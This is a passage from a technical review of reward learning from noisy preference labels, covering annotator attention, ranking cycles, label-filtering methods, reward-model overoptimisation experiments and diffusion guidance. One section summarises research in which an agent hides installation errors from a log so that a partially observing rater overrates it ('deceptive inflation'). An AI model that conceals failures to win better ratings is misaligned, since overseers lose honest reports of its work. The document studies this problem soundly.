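The default is a tendency to choose one option for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its position on the screen or its familiar format. Attention, which is never negative, measures how strongly the true difference in value between the options affects the choice.

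The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh better decisions against the effort of gathering information. The annotator maximises the average payoff minus κ times the mutual information between the evidence and the choice. This mutual information is the average KL divergence between the annotator's choices given the evidence and their habitual choices. The problem is therefore KL-regularised optimisation again, with habit in place of the reference model. Its solution multiplies the habitual odds by exp(payoff gap/κ), so attention is 1/κ and falls as information becomes harder to gather. Xing treats the formula as an approximation because the derivation covers choices given particular evidence rather than the average over all the evidence an annotator might see.

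Low attention can therefore hide a large gap, for example when one answer contains a serious mistake that takes an hour to find. Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose a developer knows that two answers differ by 2 but not which is better, and wants at most a 5% chance of choosing wrongly. With no default, Xing's lower bound is 21 labels when attention is 0.2 and about 2,000 when it is 0.02. Evenly split pairs are the most informative to label in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but they may be the least informative if the split comes from low attention.

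### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. For three answers, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. This holds if attention is equal on every pair and there are no defaults, since equal attention only rescales the true gaps, but it usually doesn't hold if attention is unequal.

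In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The table uses one of the scales he considers.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share of labels for the better answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.12 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.98 |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 1.11 |

Most annotators choose the better answer in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, whereas consistent gaps would add up to 0. When log-odds are small, the fit is approximately the consistent set of gaps closest to the recorded ones by least squares. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, this approximation subtracts a third of the excess from each step, which turns A's lead over B from 0.4 into about −0.27. The exact logistic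 fit gives −0.12, which is closer to zero but still has the wrong sign.

The projection weights each pair by how often annotators compare it, so the ranking also depends on the developer's choice of pairs. In the small-log-odds approximation, A would rank first if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Collecting more labels in the original proportions makes the wrong ranking more likely.

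As with proxy B, rescaling the reward or limiting the optimiser can't repair this error. A method that looks for the answer that wins every pairwise majority would choose A, but it relies on there being no defaults, since defaults can make the majority wrong.

### What comparison labels cannot identify

Xing also proves that labels alone can't separate the true reward from attention and defaults. If there are no defaults, any reward that agrees with the majority on every compared pair can explain the labels. For example, true rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit the table as well as 2, 1 and 0 if attention is lower on the two pairs that include A. If defaults can take any value, every reward fits, including one that ranks C first.

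Neither a larger model nor a Bayesian prior by itself solves this. A developer can still calculate a posterior mean, but the prior determines which of the equally good explanations get the most weight.

Defaults can also be wrong without creating cycles. For example, annotators might give every confident answer the same undeserved bonus. The log-odds would still pass the cycle test, and the fitted score would be attention times the true reward, plus the bonus for confident answers. The learned reward can therefore fit the labels well and still rank answers incorrectly.

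### Cycles in chatbot votes

Xing applied the cycle test to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. He dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The cyclic part, which no set of scores can reproduce, accounted for 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds. Sampling noise creates some cyclic structure even when a Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulated datasets, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

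The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and perhaps 0.0013 of that remains after allowing for sampling noise. The result also depends on how one treats ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each model raises the p-value to 0.06, and the excess is no longer statistically significant if one also includes sparsely compared pairs.

Attention is only one possible explanation. The votes combine many prompts and voters, which Xing notes can also create cycles. Uniform flips can create them too, and in an earlier example they made the gaps between three outputs inconsistent. The test therefore can't show whether noise varies between items.

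The results are also weak evidence about the individual answers that a reward model ranks, because the items here are whole language models. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one pair, so there are no cycles to examine.

### Response times and gaze

Xing's second study uses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap in quality between the bars, so the true gap is known. They also recorded response times and eye movements.

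The gap affected some people's choices much more than others'. Each additional level of the gap raised the log-odds of a correct choice by between 0.45 and 2.70, depending on the person. At a gap of one level, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. If annotators who differ this much label different pairs, some pairs in the pooled data will have noisier labels than others because of who labeled them.

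A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap in quality. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of that gap. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Each extra second spent looking at one bar relative to the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one extra level of quality. Gaze may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already about to choose.

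This is direct evidence of unequal sensitivity, but it comes from a visual task and doesn't show how much attention varies when people judge long answers from a language model.

### Annotators with different aims

Labels can show the same pattern when all the annotators are careful but want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be the annotator's identity, their instructions or the day of the week.

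They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such labels ranks items by their Borda count, which is an item's average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give each item any score. It explains the reversal in Xing's example, where B ranks above A because B wins an average of 64% (40% against A and 88% against C), while A wins 60% against both B and C.

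Suppose that 48% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 12% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that nobody makes mistakes. The pooled labels favour A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, as in the table. But if each annotator values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, B has the highest average value, 1.28 against 1.20 for A, so the same fitted ranking is now correct if the designer cares about average value.

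The Borda count can also rank answers differently from average value, because it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of the users prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. Suppose leaving the grant out is worth 1 to the 80% of users who are from high-income families, including it is worth 10 to the other 20%, and each group gets 0 from the other answer. Including the grant has the higher average value, 2 against 0.8, but it loses 80% of comparisons.

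Fitting numerical scores by least squares would recover the average value if people used the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose learning a distribution of scores for each response. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict between the two aims. Penalising responses with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This spread would remain even with unlimited labels, unlike the uncertainty behind most pessimistic rewards.

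### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may also judge correctly from incomplete evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who see only some of an AI system's actions and their effects. The rater forms a belief about the rest and compares behaviours by their expected value under that belief. If each course of events always produces the same observations, ordinary reward learning with unlimited labels recovers how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

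In one published example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time and success is worth 4. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A skipped installation and a hidden failure both leave the log empty, so a rater who thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure values both at −0.6.

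| Action | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Try, and leave errors visible | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | −1 | 1.7 |

The learned reward reverses the whole ranking. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation, because the agent does better under the learned reward by making the rater overestimate it. A more suspicious rater doesn't necessarily help. If the rater thinks an empty log has a 90% chance of concealing a failure, they value it at −5.4, and the best action under the learned reward is to attempt a risky installation with errors visible, to avoid seeming to have hidden something. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent accepts a loss in true reward to stop the rater from underestimating it. They prove that a policy optimal only for the learned reward must show at least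 one of these faults when compared with a policy optimal only for the true reward.

These labels pass the cycle test because a single score for each log fits them perfectly. A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can include them in the model, but may still be unable to recover the true reward. In the example with the trusting rater, the labels establish only that 0.1 times the value of a hidden failure plus 0.9 times the value of skipping equals −0.6. The true values of −6 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 21 and −3, which would wrongly give hiding errors a high reward.

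Lang and colleagues tested the correction, which models the rater's beliefs, in four simulated cases where ordinary reward learning led to a suboptimal policy. It gave the optimal policy in three, but they attribute one of these to luck because their theory predicted that the labels would leave the reward ambiguous. They also prove that when the labels leave no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward.

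### Removing labels that disagree with similar items

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* presents SelectiveRM, a method intended for label noise that depends on the item. It matches each label with the reward model's predictions for other items. A match gets a higher penalty if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label and prediction disagree. The method finds the set of matches with the lowest total penalty that covers a chosen share of the data, then trains on those matches and ignores the remaining labels. It chooses the share by using Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, to estimate how many labels are wrong.

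In the main test, the experimenters converted scores from three datasets to good or bad labels, flipped labels at a rate of 20%, and trained SelectiveRM on the result. On unaltered test labels from HelpSteer, SelectiveRM had a mean squared error of 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.066 for the best competing method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM's error was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training and 0.062 for the best competing method. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained with SelectiveRM's reward was also slightly safer, scoring 0.745 on the HarmBench safety test compared with 0.727 after training with an uncorrected reward.

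These results are weaker evidence about item-dependent noise than they may appear. According to the paper's appendix, good labels were flipped with one fixed probability and bad labels with another. Such errors are scattered among similar texts, which makes them easy for SelectiveRM to find.

The method assumes that correct labels agree with those of similar items more than wrong labels do. The reverse can be true when raters pay little attention. Suppose 100 fluent answers contain the same subtle mistake, and raters miss it in 70 of them. The 30 correct labels are then the inconsistent ones, so a filter that removes 30% of labels would tend to remove those. The paper acknowledges that the method could fail if errors follow the same patterns as clean data.

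Labels may also disagree because they were made with different aims. Cleanlab flags 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but 1% to 6% in the three datasets used for testing. Siththaranjan and colleagues use HH-RLHF as an example of data that mixes two objectives, so some of the flagged labels may be sound judgements by a different standard.

### Wrong labels for reasoning steps

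Item-dependent noise also arises without human raters. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers often generate its labels automatically by having a language model continue the solution several times from a given step. They label the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two errors that arise when a reasoning step is labeled positive if any continuation sampled from it reaches the correct answer. A wrong step gets a positive label if the model corrects it in a continuation, and a correct step gets a negative label if every continuation fails because the rest of the problem is hard. With eight continuations, a wrong step that the model corrects 20% of the time gets a positive label 83% of the time. A correct step from which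 the model succeeds only 5% of the time gets a negative label 66% of the time. Sampling more continuations reduces the second error but increases the first.

To fix this, another language model first looks for continuations that explicitly correct the step in question, and these no longer count as successes. The process reward model then trains on the new labels and replaces those that differ from its own predictions by more than a threshold. It repeats this several times, lowering the threshold each time.

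| Training labels | Step-checking score (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the first stage | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After both stages | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, nearly doubles, while best-of-8 accuracy on mathematics problems rises by 4.4 percentage points. Choosing the most common of the eight answers gives 75.8% accuracy, so the improved reward model adds almost nothing to majority voting in this test. Xie and colleagues did not use the improved model for reinforcement learning.

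They justify the second stage by assuming that few wrong labels remain after the first, so a strong disagreement probably means the label is wrong. But on a test set with human labels, the corrected labels were only 67% to 71% accurate. The second stage evidently helped anyway, perhaps because the model learned the regular patterns before the irregular errors. This stage offers less protection against mistakes the model has learned to predict.

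### Measurements that could separate a small gap from a hidden one

Repeated labels on the same pair give a more precise estimate of the log-odds but don't show whether a low value comes from a small gap or low attention. They are more useful for detecting differences in annotators' aims, if the developer records who gave each label. In the 60–40 split between A and B, annotators with fixed but different preferences would give the same answer twice. If each label were instead an independent draw, two labels from the same person would agree only 52% of the time. The second label has to be collected late enough that people don't remember their first answer. Swapping the order of the answers would also show whether annotators default to one position.

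Response times add information that labels lack, and Xing recommends recording them to distinguish near-ties from large gaps that annotators missed. His experiment doesn't test that distinction, because the difference between the bars was always visible. An annotator who makes mistakes by rushing should have short response times. But one who checks two answers carefully and overlooks a factual error may take as long as one comparing equally good answers.

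*ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to learn the strength of preferences, reviews evidence that response times can help predict which item in a new pair is preferred if the noise is symmetric. Predicting relative choice probabilities requires the stricter assumption that the noise is Fechnerian, meaning that it has the same distribution for every pair. Item-dependent noise violates that assumption.

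Assisted evaluation addresses the problem more directly because it changes attention. Suppose annotators prefer one answer 60% of the time. If the true gap is 0.4 and they already see it clearly (an attention of 1), more time and better tools will leave the figure at 60%. If the gap is 2 and their attention is 0.2, help that raises attention to 1 will increase the figure to 88%. Twenty independent assisted labels would distinguish these cases with an error rate below 10%.

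A developer can't afford this for every pair, but Lang and colleagues suggest combining a small number of expensive, fully informed evaluations with many cheap ones. Xing's analysis supports using the careful evaluations on pairs that split annotators evenly and where a mistake would be dangerous. Some random checks are also necessary, because a shared default can make annotators agree almost unanimously on the wrong answer. The assistance can also introduce a default, for example if an AI critic argues more persuasively for one kind of answer. Lang and colleagues also propose letting raters question the AI system about what they couldn't observe, but getting reliable answers is still an unsolved problem.

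## Whether adjusted rewards do better in language-model experiments

Most experiments replace human annotators with a gold reward model and treat its scores as the true reward. With real annotators, nobody knows the true reward of the answers being compared, so an experiment can't settle whether an adjusted reward works better. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and the experimenters may then flip some of the labels. They train a smaller reward model on these labels, optimise its score, and track how the gold score changes.

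### Overoptimisation without label noise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained the reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the learned rewards with best-of-n and with PPO.

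Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and measure the gold score from its starting value. The average gold score followed a different curve for each optimiser:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two optimisers and depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times as large. If the score peaks at 4 nats (about 150 drafts), the gain disappears at 16 nats (about 24 million drafts). Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

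Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

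Each label favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no noise. The gold score still fell, because the reward models were imperfect and trained on limited data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they did little better than chance. More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not help. An adjustment can therefore help in such an experiment for reasons unrelated to label noise.

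The fall also rules out an independent Gaussian error of constant variance, because with such an error a higher learned score would always mean a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other distribution or another cause.

Rescaling the rewards would probably not have prevented the decline. It does not change which response best-of-n selects. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so multiplying the reward by a constant would only have multiplied the gradient, and Adam, the algorithm that updated the model's weights, largely cancels such a change.

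Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A larger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same as without a penalty. The penalty worked like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. An adjusted reward could likewise look better after a fixed number of steps only because it slows the policy down. To show that the reward itself is better, an experimenter has to find a higher gold score at the same divergence.

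That comparison is fair only between runs that use the same optimiser. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and it eventually peaked at a higher gold score.

### What added noise does by itself

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on unaltered labels and another after flipping 30% of them. They used each to train a language model with PPO, and a public reward model served as the gold model. The gold score kept improving with the unaltered labels but declined late in training when 30% were flipped.

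On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained using the unaltered labels had a win rate of 74.3%, and the policy trained using the flipped labels had a win rate of 48.7%. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't come from comparing the two policies with each other. The paper's main tests compare policies with a set of reference answers. If these win rates were measured in the same way, flipping the labels removed the policy's entire advantage over the reference answers.

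The unaltered labels also contained errors. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 30% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data are wrong. If 25% are wrong and an experimenter flips a random 30% of all the labels, the share of wrong labels rises to 40%, close to the 50% at which labels carry no information. The experiment then compares two noisy datasets.

The policy trained on flipped labels also moved further from the reference model. If flips only compressed the reward, it would have moved less, because a KL-regularised optimiser moves less when the gaps between rewards are smaller. The reward model may have learned errors that the policy could exploit, or the training code may have standardised the rewards, which would remove the compression. Because the policies diverged from the reference model by different amounts, their win rates reflect both the quality of the reward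 and the amount of optimisation.

Milder noise does less damage. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and trained with ordinary DPO, the win rate, counting each tie as half a win, fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, added 15% label noise to the training data of a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model. Every method they tested reached a lower gold score with the noise than without it.

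A larger experiment suggests how far a developer should optimise with a given dataset. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label responses to 1,000 prompts, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their square-root-logarithmic curve fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%. They recommend letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would allow about 2.3 more nats.

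One can combine this rule with the earlier bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, under which flipping 25% of labels is like losing three quarters of the data. The divergence should then be about 1.4 nats smaller at a 25% flip rate and about 3.2 nats smaller at 40%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the two results make different assumptions about the noise and the training method.

### Corrected losses and filtered labels

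Zhang and colleagues also tested several ways of handling flipped labels. The table shows how often reward models with 3 billion parameters preferred the right answer, averaged over five tests. The "corrected" loss comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, the "conservative" loss uses softened targets, and ROPO gives less weight to suspect labels.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
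|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Conservative loss | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Corrected loss | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| ROPO | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| Collaborative filtering | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

When 20% of labels are flipped, the conservative loss, the corrected loss and ROPO all do better than the ordinary loss. At 40%, all three do worse than the ordinary loss. The corrected loss probably does worse because of its variance. When the assumed flip rate is 40%, it multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 3 and subtracts twice the loss for the reversed label. The result is correct on average, but each wrong label can distort the fit much more, and removing that error takes far more data.

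Zhang and colleagues' collaborative method trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. The pairs also come in order from easy to hard. The method drops 20% of each batch when the rate of added flips is 0% or 20%, and 30% when it is 40%.

Its advantage over the ordinary loss is 4.3 points without added flips and 5.4 points with 40% added flips, so most of the gain doesn't depend on them. The method may be removing errors that were already in the data, or the order of the examples may help by itself.

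Letting a single reward model filter its own labels works much less well than collaborative filtering. Discarding labels that conflict with the model's predictions can reinforce its mistakes. At a flip rate of 40%, the self-filtering model scored 67.6% on RewardBench, compared with 71.5% for a model trained on the pairs from easy to hard without filtering and 74.4% with collaborative filtering.

The methods ranked differently when Zhang and colleagues applied them to DPO. Across three tasks and three noise levels, the collaborative version averaged a tie-adjusted win rate of 76.3%. The corrected loss came second at 71.6%, ahead of ordinary DPO, even though the reward model trained with that loss had been slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model when 40% of labels were flipped.

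### Averages and uncertainty penalties

Pessimistic rewards were among the first adjustments tested with noisy labels. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on data with 25% label noise, and repeated the test with 35%. At both noise levels, ensembles raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, with best-of-n and with PPO using a small KL penalty. When the researchers extended PPO to 10,000 steps at 25% noise, the gold score under the ensembles stayed close to its best value. They concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

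Yang and colleagues tested their Bayesian penalty on best-of-n, using a reward model with 70 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. The labels came directly from the gold model. They drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, enough for a divergence of about 8.4 nats. Without a penalty, the gold score began to fall when the number of answers was large. Subtracting a multiple of the estimated standard deviation or variance gave considerably better results, and the two penalties worked about equally well.

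These best-of-n comparisons are easier to interpret than most PPO results. The divergence of best-of-n depends almost entirely on the number of drafts, so two rewards applied to the same number of drafts have nearly the same divergence. Any advantage from a penalty must therefore come from ranking the drafts differently, not merely from slowing the optimiser.

Yang and colleagues also found that the plain average of several reward models, which includes no penalty for disagreement, did significantly better than one reward model. Averaging helps because errors that differ between the models partly cancel, and the average is closer to the posterior mean than to a pessimistic score. Comparing a pessimistic ensemble only with a single reward model therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from pessimism, so the right baseline is the plain average of the same models.

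In the tests by Zhang and colleagues without added label flips, averaging two independently trained reward models improved the RewardBench score less than training two models collaboratively. Averaging raised the score from 66.5% to 68.8%, while the collaboratively trained models scored 76.4% and 77.6% individually.

### When ensembles still overoptimise

Dai and colleagues obtained less encouraging results for ensembles. They relabelled 30,000 data points with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and used them to train reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO. Each ensemble combined four reward models, using either the minimum score or a variance penalty. They report that most of the existing methods they tried still overoptimised, and that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

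These results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues because of the models, the data or the training settings. Given this difference, one stable run of 10,000 steps is not evidence that ensembles prevent overoptimisation in general.

Limiting the learned reward didn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues tested a method that trains the policy to keep the learned reward near a chosen threshold. They set the threshold at the learned reward where the gold score had started to fall in earlier runs. The method held the learned reward near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Two policies can have the same average learned reward and very different gold scores.

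Their own method applies pessimism to unfamiliar text. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in the answers it was trained on. During PPO, a token counts as unfamiliar if its predicted probability is below about 1 in 10,000, so the method doesn't rely on disagreement among several reward models. It gives the text after such a token a very low value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged.

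Before testing the method, they checked whether the learned reward was more often wrong about answers containing unfamiliar tokens. They collected answers produced during ordinary PPO training and compared each with an answer from the initial model. Across three runs, the learned reward agreed with the gold model in 72% to 76% of cases when the new answer contained only familiar tokens, but in only 58% to 62% when it contained unfamiliar ones. Answers with unfamiliar tokens also became more common as training continued.

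With this penalty, the gold score rose throughout training at all three reward-model sizes, even at divergences where runs with only a KL penalty had begun to overoptimise. In the test with 15% label noise, the method also avoided overoptimisation and did better than the alternatives. But it relies on the reward model being accurate on familiar text, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. If annotators consistently overrate a common kind of answer, its tokens are familiar, so the penalty does nothing.

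Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies. The table shows the win rates converted to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The initial model had a rating of 1178.

| Method | Rating after 79 steps | Rating after 158 steps |
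|---|---|---|
| PPO with one reward model | 1182 | 1164 |
| PPO with the minimum of an ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
| PPO with the penalty on unfamiliar text | 1225 | 1254 |

By the end of training, the policy trained on one reward model was worse than the initial model. Using the ensemble's minimum reward prevented most of this decline, but the final policy won only 52% of comparisons with the initial model. The policy trained with the penalty on unfamiliar text won 62%. According to Zhang and colleagues, UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, so GPT-4o's judgments may share some of the original labeller's preferences and errors.

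### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Xu and colleagues tested their pessimistic fine-tuning on TL;DR, a standard dataset for summarising forum posts. They used a reward model to choose among sampled summaries. The chosen summaries beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic one. This is a substantial gain, though the human summaries still won most comparisons. These two win rates don't show how the benefit would change with the amount of label noise.

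They then used the pessimistic reward for PPO without a KL penalty. The resulting policy moved far from the distribution of the training data and still performed well. On summarisation, it generally matched or exceeded three other methods, including DPO. On a dataset of film reviews where the true reward is available, it earned significantly more true reward than the alternatives.

This is evidence that a large divergence is not harmful in itself if the reward is accurate on the outputs the policy reaches, though a different optimiser or a longer run might still find errors the fine-tuning missed.

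Pessimism also helped a little in one test without a separate reward model. Dai and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with RPO, a version of DPO derived from the worst plausible reward. In practice, RPO adds a term that keeps the probability of the base policy's answers high. DPO beat the initial model 65.9% of the time, and RPO 70.6%. Both lost most of their comparisons with PPO trained with the penalty on unfamiliar text.

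### What the gold-model design leaves out

Most of these experiments compare an adjusted reward with an unadjusted learned reward, so they support the claim that a developer with imperfect labels can improve on the learned reward by adjusting it. They provide much less evidence about whether the best reward differs from the true reward, because they use the gold model only to measure results and don't optimise against it. Razin and colleagues did optimise the gold reward, but they varied where the training pairs came from instead of adding noise.

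Random flips are also easier to detect with a reward model than human mistakes that follow a pattern. Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, then took the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Under ordinary training, 78% of these pairs had flipped labels, and collaborative filtering raised this only to 83%.

An ensemble can't average out a human bias that all its members have learned, so one that works with 25% or even 35% random noise may still fail with a smaller amount of systematic noise.

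Dai and colleagues also point out that a model's judgements are more consistent than people's. A gold model is itself learned and has its own biases. If it favours long answers, the experiment treats length as part of the true reward. After strong optimisation, the policy may produce answers unlike anything in the gold model's training data, and then the gold score can be wrong too. The policy may appear to improve because the gold model and the reward model used to train the policy make the same mistake.

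### A more direct test

To separate the competing explanations, an experimenter would give the same optimiser four rewards: the gold reward, and a raw score, a posterior mean and a pessimistic score derived from the same noisy labels. The experimenter would tune β separately for each reward so that the policies had equal divergence, and compare their gold scores at several divergences.

Optimizing the gold reward directly shows how much an adjustment could improve on the raw score. Suppose that at 5 nats, optimizing the gold reward raises the gold score by 2, and optimizing the raw score raises it by 1.2. An adjustment that raises it by 1.4 then recovers a quarter of the 0.8 difference. Without the gold reward for comparison, we couldn't tell whether an improvement of 0.2 was most of what was possible or only a small part.

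Xu and colleagues prove that the gold reward does at least as well as the other rewards under best-of-n with a fixed number of drafts. The same is true under an exact KL-regularised optimiser at a fixed divergence. If a learned reward did better than the gold reward under policy-gradient training, the cause would have to be the limits of that optimiser or sampling error.

Comparing the posterior mean with the pessimistic score would test the developer's beliefs. If those beliefs are correct, pessimism can't raise the average gold score under best-of-n, so an increase would mean that the estimated posterior overrated some of the uncertain answers. The plain average of an ensemble should be a separate entry, since it may approximate the posterior mean poorly.

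The experiments should test more than uniform random label flips. One version could flip 15% or 30% of labels at random, and another could concentrate the same number of errors on one kind of answer, such as long answers with a subtle mistake. A third could give some answers many labels and others only one. Shrinkage and pessimism should help most in the third, because the reward model can learn which scores rest on little evidence. Neither should help much with errors concentrated on one kind of answer unless the prior or the noise model allows for them.

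An experimenter could start with best-of-n, which would take little compute. Yang and colleagues' design already provides thousands of drafts for each prompt, and all four rewards could score the same drafts without training a new policy. Policy-gradient runs would take more compute and would need several random seeds for each reward, because the differences may be small. People, or a judge unrelated to the gold model, could then check a sample of the final answers for signs of faults that the gold model shares with the learned rewards.

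## What adjusted rewards do when they steer image, video and crystal generators

Most image, video and crystal generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models, which begin with random noise and turn it into a sample over many small steps. Guidance uses a reward to steer those steps without changing the model's weights. The reward therefore has to score samples that are still partly noise, whereas the language-model experiments scored finished answers. Even a developer who knew the true reward, r*, could not apply it directly to these partly noisy samples.

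### The right reward for an unfinished sample

Guidance usually aims to produce each finished sample x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(λ · r(x))

Here p is the unguided model's distribution and λ is the guidance strength. This is the KL-regularised optimum derived earlier, with β = 1/λ, as Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) note in *Are we really tilting?*.

An unfinished sample z can still turn into many finished ones. The target multiplies the probability of each finished sample by exp(λ · r), so it multiplies the probability of z by the average of that factor over everything the unguided model might make from z. The correct reward for z is therefore

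(1/λ) · log E[exp(λ · r(finished sample)), given z]

At each step, the sampler adds a push in the direction that raises this value fastest. Once the noise is gone, the formula gives r itself.

Suppose λ = 1. Without guidance, one blurry image has an equal chance of becoming a picture with reward 0 or reward 4, while another always becomes a picture with reward 2.5. The average final reward is 2 for the first image and 2.5 for the second, but the formula gives 3.3 and 2.5. The first image should get the higher reward because guidance also acts on the later steps, where it raises the chance of the reward-4 picture from 50% to 98%.

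Hahami and colleagues derived this same formula as an optimistic reward for an uncertain reward model, where using it meant accepting gambles that a risk-neutral developer would reject. It is correct here because the uncertainty is about how sampling will end, which guidance can change. If the developer instead knew exactly what the first image would look like, but noisy labels left it unclear whether that image was worth 0 or 4, no later step could improve the odds. The first image would then be worth 2, and the second would be the better choice. A developer with both problems should replace each finished sample's reward with its posterior mean, then put those means into the formula.

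### How noisy labels change the guidance strength

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the target as p(x) · [exp(r(x))]^w, where w is the guidance strength. Like 1/β earlier, w multiplies the reward, so doubling w makes up for label noise that halves every reward gap.

Flipped labels are harder to offset because they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If 10% of labels are flipped and the fit doesn't correct for this, a w of 1.95 restores a true gap of 4 but stretches a true gap of 1 to 1.52.

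A larger w also magnifies errors in the learned reward. If the learned reward overrates a sample by 1, guidance makes that sample 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to the others, at w = 1 and 7 times as likely at w = 1.95. Developers usually choose w by looking at the results, so they may correct for compressed rewards without noticing, while also amplifying the remaining errors.

### Why common implementations miss the target

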